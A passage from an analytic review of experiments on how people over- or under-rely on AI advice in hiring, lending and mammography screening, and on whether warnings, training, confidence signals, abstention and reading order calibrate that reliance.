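Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that people cannot adequately identify and counter an AI's bias. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The candidates were equally good, so accepting the advice did not mean interviewing a worse one, and a person who can't choose between equals might sensibly let the AI decide. Participants also had no reason to look for bias, because the researchers had told them the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time. Each participant saw severely biased advice only once, so they could not notice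 a pattern over many decisions. An alert participant could have seen that the AI had recommended both white men and neither of the other two candidates, but a single case might be a coincidence.

Participants with a low opinion of the AI were still influenced by it. When it was severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, those who called its recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to choose a white majority than with no AI. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias that matched common stereotypes, such as favouring white men for high-status jobs, changed choices by only 4% on average, compared with 49.3% when the bias ran against stereotype. People may recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one, although these comparisons were exploratory.

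Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily people link groups with ideas, in this case race with social status. Taking the test first made participants up to 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit stereotypes. A 2025 University of Washington press release presents this as a 13% drop in bias and suggests that companies could use such tests in training.

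The evidence that the test helps people resist a biased AI is thin. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the specific comparisons behind the 13% figure was significant. Wilson and colleagues also don't report that the effect varied with the AI's advice, so the test may have changed whom people preferred in general without making them better at resisting a biased AI. People's scores on the test did not help predict their decisions.

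### Professionals who mostly ignored the AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission ran a larger experiment with people who make such decisions for a living. They tested whether human oversight, which EU law requires for high-risk AI, prevents discrimination. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from personnel and half from banking.

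The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received money and decided how much to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Personnel staff earned more if the person they hired was good at sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more.

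A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told each group which kind it had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen could also show the bias, with two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female". These professionals had far more warning than Wilson's participants or the recruiter with 200 vacancies.

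Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but seldom followed either. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Someone who followed the AI in one decision out of ten and tossed a coin for the rest would agree with it just as often. With either AI, most participants would have earned significantly more by accepting all the advice. On average, those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion.

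The Commission's summaries of the experiment report two compatible findings. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its developers had made it fair. Together, these findings mean that the professionals followed little advice from either AI. A reader who saw only the later summary could easily conclude that they had followed the discriminatory AI obediently.

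Although the professionals ignored most of the advice, it still affected whom they chose. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, choices were biased against women and Italians.

A small influence from AI can reverse a small human preference. Suppose that professionals deciding alone choose the woman in 52% of pairs with one man and one woman. If they then follow an AI in one decision out of ten, and it recommends the man in 80% of such pairs, they will choose the woman in about 49%. The group would have changed from favouring women to favouring men, although almost nobody would feel that the AI was making the decisions.

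The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none. They had stated these preferences before seeing any applicants, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), concludes that human and algorithmic biases can intersect instead of cancelling out. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

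The experiment also suggests that unfair advice can be more accurate than fair advice. The generic hiring AI predicted applicants' performance with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair one. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. But if the difference is real, a professional paid for results had a reason to prefer the discriminatory advice.

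### Why did one group follow the advice and the other ignore it?

The most likely explanation is that only Gaudeul's professionals had their own reasons to prefer one candidate over another. Wilson and colleagues had made the candidates equal, so even a weak recommendation could decide the choice. The applicants in Gaudeul's European experiment differed in age, education, income and interview score. The professionals had also just stated which of these they cared about, which probably made them more likely to apply their own criteria.

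The professionals' confidence in their own judgment may have added to this. In interviews, they said they could judge an individual's circumstances better than an AI could, and they doubted that it could rate a job interview. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, described earlier, also overrode a good deal of sound advice.

Other differences between the studies could have contributed. Gaudeul and colleagues paid people for good choices and warned them about discrimination, while Wilson and colleagues did neither. But the warning can't explain why professionals also ignored the fair AI. Researchers would have to give professionals and members of the public the same applicants and the same advice to find out how much each difference mattered.

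In both studies, biased advice moved people's choices towards the group it favoured, and people did not identify and reject the biased advice.

### Does it matter which AI gives the advice?

An older experiment suggests that people pass on the bias of some models more than others, though its results are not entirely clear. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) used data the researchers had collected from American online workers in 2019. Participants read eight short professional biographies and had to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation, such as surgeon. Half the biographies in each occupation were of women, and the researchers had removed names as far as they could.

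Some participants had no AI. Others got recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler model based on which words appeared in the text, or from a program that chose at random. The display looked the same for all three. The table gives the percentage of women correctly picked minus the percentage of men, so a negative number means men were correctly picked at a higher rate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

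| | Paralegal | Surgeon | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9* | −6 | +10* |
| Neural network alone | +11* | −7* | +3 |
| People with neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Word-based model alone | +23* | −16* | +4 |
| People with word-based model | +15* | −16* | +7 |
| People with random advice | +7 | −13* | +3 |

People who used the neural network showed no significant gender gap in any of the six occupations tested. People who used the word-based model showed large gaps for paralegals and surgeons, in the same directions as the model's. They accepted 70% to 81% of its wrong recommendations, while people who used the neural network accepted 50% to 66% of its wrong ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model's choices easier to understand and so trusted them more, but this is a guess, because nobody saw an explanation of either model.

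Random advice could not have favoured men, yet people who received it were 13 points worse at recognising female surgeons than male ones. So much of the 16-point gap with the word-based model may have come from the participants themselves. Like the neural network, random advice left no significant gap for paralegals or teachers. The neural network may therefore have helped mainly by interrupting people's habits, and not because its advice was fair. It had significant gaps of its own in three of the six occupations.

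Fairness and accuracy also conflicted here. In every occupation, people were more accurate with the word-based model than with the neural network, even though they accepted more of the word-based model's errors.

### Recruiters at work

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 real vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. (Kaya works for Jobindex.) For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through the list and then search the database themselves, or skip the list and only search. They could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

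Kaya and Bogers took the share of available women who were chosen and divided it by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were chosen at equal rates. A rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats any ratio below 0.8 as unacceptable, although the rule has no particular standing in Denmark.

| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations | 0.70 |
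| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |
| Of these, taken from the list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced group than the software's top recommendations, even when they picked from the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest results. But recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kinds of jobs involved. Comparing the list with the candidates recruiters chose from it gives stronger evidence, because both concern the same vacancies.

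It is less clear that the recruiters were correcting unfairness. Names and gender were hidden, so they could hardly have been trying to add women. They may have valued something in the CVs that the software underrated. The ratio also compares their choices with all the available CVs rather than with equally qualified candidates, so it can't prove discrimination at 0.85 or fairness at a higher value. It is also not known who eventually got the jobs.

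The recruiters' behaviour doesn't contradict Wilson's results, because the recruiters could reject the entire list and search more than 180,000 CVs, whereas Wilson's participants had to choose three of four suitable candidates.

Job seekers trust a human decision more than a statistical check. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), people chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human made the final decision than if AI alone did, a significantly larger effect than that of a bias audit. Yet in the example of the 200 vacancies, only an audit would have revealed the problem, because the human decision-maker had no reason to reject any of the recommendations and approved them all.

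### Unequal errors in radiology

Medical software can be unfair in the same way. In *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a European Society of Radiology subcommittee, Parkar, Offiah and colleagues (2025) share Holm and colleagues' concern about groups that are under-represented in an AI's training data. Overreliance could also harm patients in these groups more than others, even if radiologists treat everyone alike.

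Suppose that the software flags 90% of cancers in one group of women and 80% in another, and that radiologists confirm 95% of the flagged cancers. Suppose also that, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers find 71% of the cancers the software misses when they work without AI, and 39% when they work with it.

| | Software flags 90% of cancers | Software flags 80% of cancers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
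| Found if radiologists search unflagged scans as well as they would without AI | 92.6% | 90.2% | 2.4 points |
| Found if AI makes them miss more on unflagged scans | 89.4% | 83.8% | 5.6 points |

Radiologists make up for much of the software's inequality if they search every scan as carefully as they would without it. If they take a missing mark as a sign that there is no cancer, the gap between the two groups more than doubles. This harms the women in the second group more because the software leaves more of their cancers unmarked.

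A radiologist could not detect this gap from any single reading, and her experience would not help much. If she reads 5,000 scans a year, a tenth of them from the second group, and six women in 1,000 have cancer, she will see about three women with cancer from that group each year. The software will miss one such cancer every year or two.

By a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need about 200 cancers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80%. At six cancers per 1,000 women, they would have to screen about 33,000 women from the smaller group. If that group makes up a tenth of those screened, the total is about 330,000 women, three times the size of the MASAI trial.

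Parkar and colleagues call on radiology departments to audit their AI for bias. Departments could do this sooner by running the software on stored scans from patients whose cancers they already know about, but they would need to know which group each patient belonged to. Jobindex lacked this information for many candidates because it stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021, to keep recruiters from taking it into account. Kaya and Bogers had to infer those candidates' gender from their first names to measure the fairness of its software.

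## Can warnings, training and confidence signals calibrate reliance?

General warnings make people check AI advice more, but there is little evidence that they help people tell wrong advice from right. Signals about the individual case look more promising, although they can also mislead people.

A method calibrates reliance only if people accept wrong advice less often without also accepting correct advice less often. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 yes/no decisions, and a warning makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept any recommendation. They catch one more error but reject nine more correct recommendations. The warning reduces overreliance but makes their decisions less accurate. In screening, finding one more cancer might justify nine needless callbacks, but the radiologist would still be no better at knowing when to trust the software.

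### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two kinds of instruction on 93 people, nine-tenths of them full-time students. The participants acted as personnel staff and had up to ten minutes for each of two vacancies to choose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The researchers planted three errors in each set of applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title.

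All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking the assessments was essential. Another group read that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards.

| | Basic description | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
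| Detail pages opened, first vacancy | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second vacancy | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first vacancy | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second vacancy | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detail pages people opened for the first vacancy (p = 0.03), but they did not choose significantly more suitable applicants for either vacancy. For the second vacancy, the significant increase in checking was on pages with transcripts of a chatbot's personality interview, but participants could find the planted errors only on other pages.

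With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an average improvement of a third of an applicant. There may also have been little room to improve, because every group averaged more than four suitable choices out of five. If the dashboard's top five included both overrated applicants, someone who accepted that list would have made at most three.

People who received the warning rated their decisions more highly than people who did not (p = 0.05), but the two groups decided equally well, so the warning was not much of a safeguard. The higher ratings partly reflect extra effort, because two of the four questions behind them were about how thoroughly people had checked.

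The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible but did not significantly change how much they checked or whom they chose. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they reached a decision, but not when they were accountable for the outcome. By that reasoning, asking a radiologist to record which areas she examined might help more than reminding her that she signs the report.

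The experiment also varied how much the dashboard condensed its data. Some participants saw one matching score for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants with separate ratings spent longer on the overview page (181 seconds versus 106 for the first vacancy), but this may be because three ratings take longer to read than one. The separate ratings did not lead to more checking elsewhere or to significantly better choices.

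The paper's abstract nevertheless recommends warnings and less condensed data to improve decisions. The main evidence for this is that people who checked more chose more suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.49 for the pages where the errors could be found. But conscientious people may both check more and choose better, so this does not show that making people check more will improve their choices.

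A more specific warning did not work either. In the European hiring and lending experiment, professionals who knew that their AI favoured men followed it as often as other professionals followed a fair AI.

### Training on the AI's mistakes

Qazi and colleagues' first trial showed that wrong advice from a chatbot can still mislead physicians who have taken a 20-hour AI course. Radiologists probably already know that software makes mistakes, so a general course may be less useful than teaching them the specific errors of the program they use, for example that it misses small cancers in dense tissue or often marks harmless folds of skin. Ibrahim and colleagues write that even skilled professionals rely on wrong output partly because they are taught too little about where systems are error-prone or too confident.

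Practice on real examples could teach such patterns. A trainee would read a scan, see the software's grade, make her decision and then learn the biopsy result. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments from 2006 and 2008 in which people who had encountered a system's errors checked its output more afterwards. But their own results show that more checking does not always lead to better decisions.

The quiz tournament is more encouraging, because teams that got immediate feedback became much better at choosing between AIs that disagreed. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters still rejected some of a perfect AI's recommendations after practising with feedback. Feedback on a few cases may not overcome people's confidence in their own judgement.

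If the software is wrong about one all-clear in 1,500, a realistic practice set would also contain almost no errors, so the instructor has to add many more. A trainee who sees an error in every fifth case may then distrust the software in the clinic, unless she also learns how rare its errors are. To find out whether this kind of practice works better than a lecture, researchers would have to give one group practice and another a lecture of the same length, then test them on new cases that include right and wrong advice.

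*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combined the two approaches. Second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with an AI chatbot. The case for short exercises aimed at the user's own biases, such as the implicit association test in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, is weaker.

### Planted errors

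A radiologist's training may fade if she then works for months without noticing an error. To deal with rare threats, airport security uses threat image projection, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and soon tells the screener whether she found or missed each one. This gives her weapons to find even on days when nobody is carrying one, and it lets supervisors measure how often she misses them.

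A breast clinic could do something similar by adding old scans of proven cancers that the software had cleared. In the earlier screening example, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year sees only about three wrong all-clears, and she may never find out that they were wrong. Planting one of these old scans each week would add about 50 a year. The share of all-clears that were wrong would rise from about 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 85, and she would have only 1% more scans to read.

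The clinic would also learn roughly how often the radiologist misses such cases. If she missed 20 of the 50 planted cancers, her estimated miss rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is imprecise, but a year of ordinary reading would give the clinic only three cases to judge by.

Planted errors probably need prompt feedback to work. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the AI missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases, but these frequent errors alone did not protect the readers.

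The clinic would also have to count the healthy women called back unnecessarily. If the tests made the radiologist wary enough to call back an extra 0.5% of the women she screened, she would call back about 25 more women a year. The tests would also be difficult to run, because a planted scan has to look like one from the clinic's own machines, with believable earlier images, and the clinic must withdraw it before it enters a real patient's record.

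### What a confidence figure has to get right

Unlike warnings, courses and planted tests, a confidence figure beside each grade might show a radiologist which of today's grades is wrong, if the figures are *calibrated*. With calibrated figures, about 95% of the grades the software marks "95%" are correct, as are about 60% of those it marks "60%", and so on.

Suppose software grades 1,000 mammograms, with 95% confidence for 800 of them and 60% for the other 200, which are mostly scans of dense tissue. Both figures are calibrated. A radiologist reading alone is right 80% of the time on both groups.

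| What she does | Right on the 800 scans | Right on the 200 scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every scan herself | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Accepts every grade | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Accepts the "95%" grades and reads the rest herself | 760 | 160 | 920 |

With the figures, she does better than either she or the software could alone. Now suppose the software is overconfident and displays "90%" for the 200 difficult scans, although it is still right about only 60% of them. She has good reason to accept those grades too, and her total falls to 880. If she had already learned to read dense scans herself, the display has caused 40 additional errors.

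Confidence scores must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as calibrated, to help people decide which answers to accept. Software that got 880 of 1,000 grades right and displayed "88%" beside every one would be perfectly calibrated, but a user could not tell from that figure which grades to accept. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the hedges based on the model's own uncertainty barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

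A confidence figure that is calibrated in one group of patients can also be badly wrong in another. In the earlier screening example, only about 5% of the AI's flags were right, but 90% would be right in a test set where half the women had cancer. Software calibrated on that test set would display "90%" during screening, when the correct figure is about 5%.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

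In a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a case-specific signal with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

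In their trial registration, Qazi and colleagues planned to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 rate each recommendation. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so it would be rating its own recommendations. The light would be red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the trial was randomised, this is good evidence that the signals improved diagnostic reasoning on these cases. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the interval runs from a trivial gain to one nearly as large as the 14-point loss from wrong advice in the first trial.

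It is less clear whether the signals calibrated reliance. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it could come from physicians rejecting more wrong advice, accepting more right advice, or both. Performance could even have fallen on the three cases with right advice. If it did not change on those, the gain on the three cases with wrong advice was about 15 points. All the physicians with signals saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped.

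The rule for red lights could encourage underreliance. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the three models' average confidence in a recommendation is 78%. The light is red, but if that confidence is calibrated, the recommendation still has a 78% chance of being right. A physician who took red to mean "probably wrong" would reject many correct recommendations.

### When the light is wrong

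The light may have been more accurate in the trial than it would be in a hospital, because the rating models were checking errors that the researchers had inserted, not ones ChatGPT had made. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes and might rate them as correct. The other two models might miss some of the same mistakes, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

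When a confidence signal shows green for a wrong recommendation, the physician has two reasons to accept it: the recommendation itself and the signal. For example, she might catch 40 of 100 wrong recommendations without a signal. If the signal marks 70 of them red and 30 green, and she then catches 80% of the red ones but only 10% of the green ones, she catches 59 in total. The signal helps overall, but she catches only three of the 30 errors marked green, when she would have caught 12 without it.

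A Dutch screening study included a case in which the AI's confidence signal was misleading. The researchers applied a measure of AI confidence to more than 40,000 past examinations, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). One was the mammogram of a 52-year-old woman, which the first radiologist had graded BI-RADS 1 and the second had graded 4. After a further review, she was called back and found to have ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI would not have recalled her, and its prediction counted as "certain", according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

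Healthcare in Europe reports that the same measure classed the prediction as uncertain for another woman whom the AI would not have recalled. With that signal, a radiologist would have known not to rely on the all-clear.

*Entropy* worked best of the measures in the study. It measures the uncertainty in a model's estimate, and is highest when the model puts the chance of cancer at 50% and falls as the estimate moves towards 0% or 100%. It can't reveal a cancer when the model wrongly puts the chance near 0%, which is the error a radiologist most needs to know about.

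### Withholding doubtful advice

An AI can abstain from giving advice on cases where it is likely to be wrong, instead of displaying low confidence. Suppose that 10 of its 100 recommendations would be wrong, and it abstains on 20 cases that include six of those errors, leaving four. Someone who used to accept six of the ten wrong recommendations would now accept at most four, even if she trusted everything the AI still recommended. But she also loses 14 correct recommendations and has to decide those cases alone.

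In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested how withholding AI advice on some decisions affects people's response to the advice they do get. The 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. For about half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two.

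| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between people with more and less confidence in their skills (p = 0.016), though the small fall in the less confident group could be due to chance. Among confident people, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in accepting advice when their first answer was wrong. Their acceptance in these cases fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session if the AI always advised, but rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, if it sometimes abstained.

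All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether abstention reduces acceptance of wrong advice. It concerns underreliance, and the result might be undesirable if the remaining advice were often wrong. The AI also abstained at random, while a useful system would abstain on the cases it was most likely to get wrong.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to relief from the mental burden of weighing so much advice. Confident participants did report less burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.6), but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point rise in acceptance. Another difference between the groups may have contributed. In the two cases where one AI abstained, the AI that always advised recommended one of two equally good options, even to people who had already chosen the other.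 The researchers found no sign that such disagreements explained the result, but the confident group had only 115 participants.

In radiology, a clinic would also have to make abstention look different from an all-clear. A radiologist used to software that marks suspicious areas might take a blank screen to mean that the software had found nothing, when it had made no judgement.

### The uncertainty-aware mammography system

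*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system, presented at the RSNA meeting in December 2026, that has three zones: reliable positive predictions, reliable negative predictions, and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own assessment.

| | Sensitivity | Share of all-clears that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
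| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

(The summary above Hall's article gives the highest sensitivity as 93%.) Specificity did not differ significantly. The figures for unassisted reading show that people read at least some of the scans, and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, calls for "larger reader studies". But Hall does not report how many readers took part or whether they used the three zones themselves. The 95% could be the accuracy of radiologists using the system, or of a rule that combined its output with readings they had already made.

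The gain is large enough to call for caution. If radiologists decided the uncertain cases on their own and found 61.7% of the cancers among them, overall sensitivity could reach 95% only if those cases included no more than about 13% of all the cancers and the system classified nearly all the others correctly. That may have happened, or the 95% may exclude the uncertain cases.

The test also differed greatly from ordinary screening. A third of the women whom unassisted readers cleared had cancer, which suggests that roughly half of the scans in the set showed cancer. In MASAI's comparison group, only about 0.2% of cleared women had cancer. The reported figures also don't separate cases where the standard AI was right from those where it was wrong, so they can't show whether the zones reduced automation bias.

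### Making people stop and think

*Cognitive forcing* adds a step that makes users think before they can see or accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions in a study of 199 people. Depending on the version, users had to ask for the AI's advice, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait for it to appear. These users accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away.

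People gave the worst ratings to the cognitive forcing designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped less when people didn't enjoy effortful thinking. Such people are more likely to overrely in the first place, so cognitive forcing may be least effective for the people at greatest risk.

Later experiments with similar steps had mixed results. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment, radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's grade, and they still did badly when the grade was wrong. Wrong advice did less harm in Rainey and colleagues' experiment, where participants answered before seeing the AI's advice. But neither experiment had a comparison group without the extra step, so we can't tell how much difference the step made.

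A 30-second wait before each of ninety scans would add 45 minutes to a radiologist's shift. In the screening example, where one all-clear in 1,500 is wrong, she would wait a total of more than 12 hours, on average, for each wrong all-clear she saw, and she might still accept it.

A clinic could save most of that time by requiring the pause only when the software's confidence is low. If that happened on one scan in ten, the 30-second pauses would add four or five minutes to a shift. But the clinic would then rely on the confidence signal to identify the scans that need a pause, and that signal would not have triggered one for the mammogram of the 52-year-old woman in the Dutch study.

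## Does it help to change who reads first or which cases the AI handles?

Warnings, training and confidence signals are meant to help users judge the AI's advice better. Work can also be arranged so that less depends on the user's judgement. This can help, but each arrangement lets through errors of its own. If a radiologist has to commit to a reading before seeing the AI's, the AI influences her less, whether it is right or wrong. In a reanalysis of ten datasets, combining separate human and AI judgements performed better than giving people AI advice, but it let through more of the AI's mistakes. Dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI saves the most work, but it can leave some scans with no human reader.

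### Four ways to arrange a reading

The mammogram from the opening scene, which showed an irregular edge and which the software wrongly graded BI-RADS 2, would be handled differently under each arrangement.

If the software's grade is on the screen from the start, the radiologist sees the 2, doubts her own judgment and enters a 2. If she has to commit first, she enters a 4, sees the software's 2, and then decides whether to change her grade. If she and the software grade the scan separately, neither grade influences the other. Because the grades differ, a rule sends the scan to a second radiologist, who decides. If the software and the radiologists divide the cases, the software clears the scan when it is confident enough, and no radiologist sees it. Otherwise, a radiologist reads the scan without the software.

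| Arrangement | Errors it prevents | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown from the start | Lesions she would have overlooked but the AI marks | Wrong grades she accepts, and unmarked tumours she doesn't search for |
| She commits first, then sees the AI | Omission errors from a shortened search, and some commission errors | Her own mistakes, when she dismisses a correct AI |
| Separate judgements, with a second radiologist to break ties | Mistakes that only she or only the AI makes, if the tie-breaker is right | Mistakes that both make, and ties broken the wrong way |
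| Cases divided between AI and radiologists | Human mistakes on cases the AI handles better, and AI mistakes on cases it hands over | Confident AI mistakes, which nobody checks |

The choice could matter a lot for the six cancers that the AI missed in the earlier screening example. Readers like those in Taib and colleagues' experiment would find about two of them if they saw the AI's advice from the start, and about four if they recorded their own readings first and didn't change them. With separate judgements, the first radiologist would flag about four and the tie-breaker would confirm about three of those, if the two radiologists' misses were unrelated. If the software cleared the six scans without a radiologist, all six cancers would be missed. These figures leave out false alarms. They also leave out the cancers that only the AI finds, which are the reason for using it.

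### Committing to a reading first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two arrangements in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output straight away. The other eight recorded their answers first, then saw the output and could revise them. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or more. The majority opinion of 10 to 13 experts counted as the right answer.

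| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Correct on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right (clear-cut findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (clear-cut findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The radiologists who saw the AI from the start reacted strongly to the triangle. They reported 20% of the findings that the AI rated just below 60% confidence, and 48% of those it rated at 60% or just above. The X-ray evidence was probably similar for both sets, so the triangle itself seems to have influenced their decisions. The gap was smaller among radiologists who answered before seeing the AI, who reported 25% and 40%.

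Answering first protected the radiologists mainly by making them ignore the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. This made poor use of an AI that was right about 94% of all findings. Their advantage when the AI was wrong mattered less than their disadvantage when it was right, because it was right much more often. The study had only 19 participants, so none of these differences in accuracy is firmly established. Fogliato and colleagues also cite two experiments with lay people, besides the cognitive forcing experiment described earlier. Answering first slightly improved accuracy in one and made no difference in the other.

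Reading order mattered little for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of these when the AI flagged them from the start and 65% when they gave their own answer first. For less urgent findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. Specialists may take more care when a mistake would be serious.

One possible benefit of seeing the AI first was that radiologists wanted second opinions more often. When they reported an urgent finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases if they had seen the AI from the start, and in 9% if they had answered first. These rates are imprecise, and some participants never asked for a second opinion. Sending every disagreement to a colleague would not depend on whether the radiologist chose to ask.

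### Combining two separate judgements

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each judge 90 of 100 scans correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both are right on 81 scans (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) and both are wrong on 1 (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). They disagree on the other 18. If a second radiologist reads those 18 and is right 90% of the time, she gets 16.2 of them right. The total is 97.2 correct scans, compared with 90 for any of the three alone.

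The gain shrinks if the AI and the first radiologist make the same mistakes, as they might when a small cancer is hard to see in dense tissue.

| Scans both get wrong | Scans both get right | Disagreements | Total correct if the tie-breaker is right 90% of the time | Total correct if she is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 18 | 97.2 | 90 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 94 | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

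When they share all ten mistakes, they never disagree, so nobody calls the second radiologist. The last column shows that the gain also disappears if the tie-breaker does no better than a coin toss, which is plausible because scans on which two competent readers disagree are likely to be difficult.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten existing datasets with about 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Two datasets concerned skin cancer, two concerned growths found during colonoscopy, and three concerned online reviews. The other three covered deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. None involved X-rays or mammograms. The researchers took judgements that people had made without AI, paired the people in every possible way, and used the second person's answer whenever the first disagreed with the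 AI. They then compared the results with the judgements of people who had received the AI's advice.

The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). The gain ranged from 0.2 points for beer reviews to 6.6 for spotting fake hotel reviews. In the four medical datasets, the gain was between 1.1 and 4.7 points, and the interval included zero in two of them.

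People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table applies the study's average rates to 100 decisions. The last row is a hypothetical comparison.

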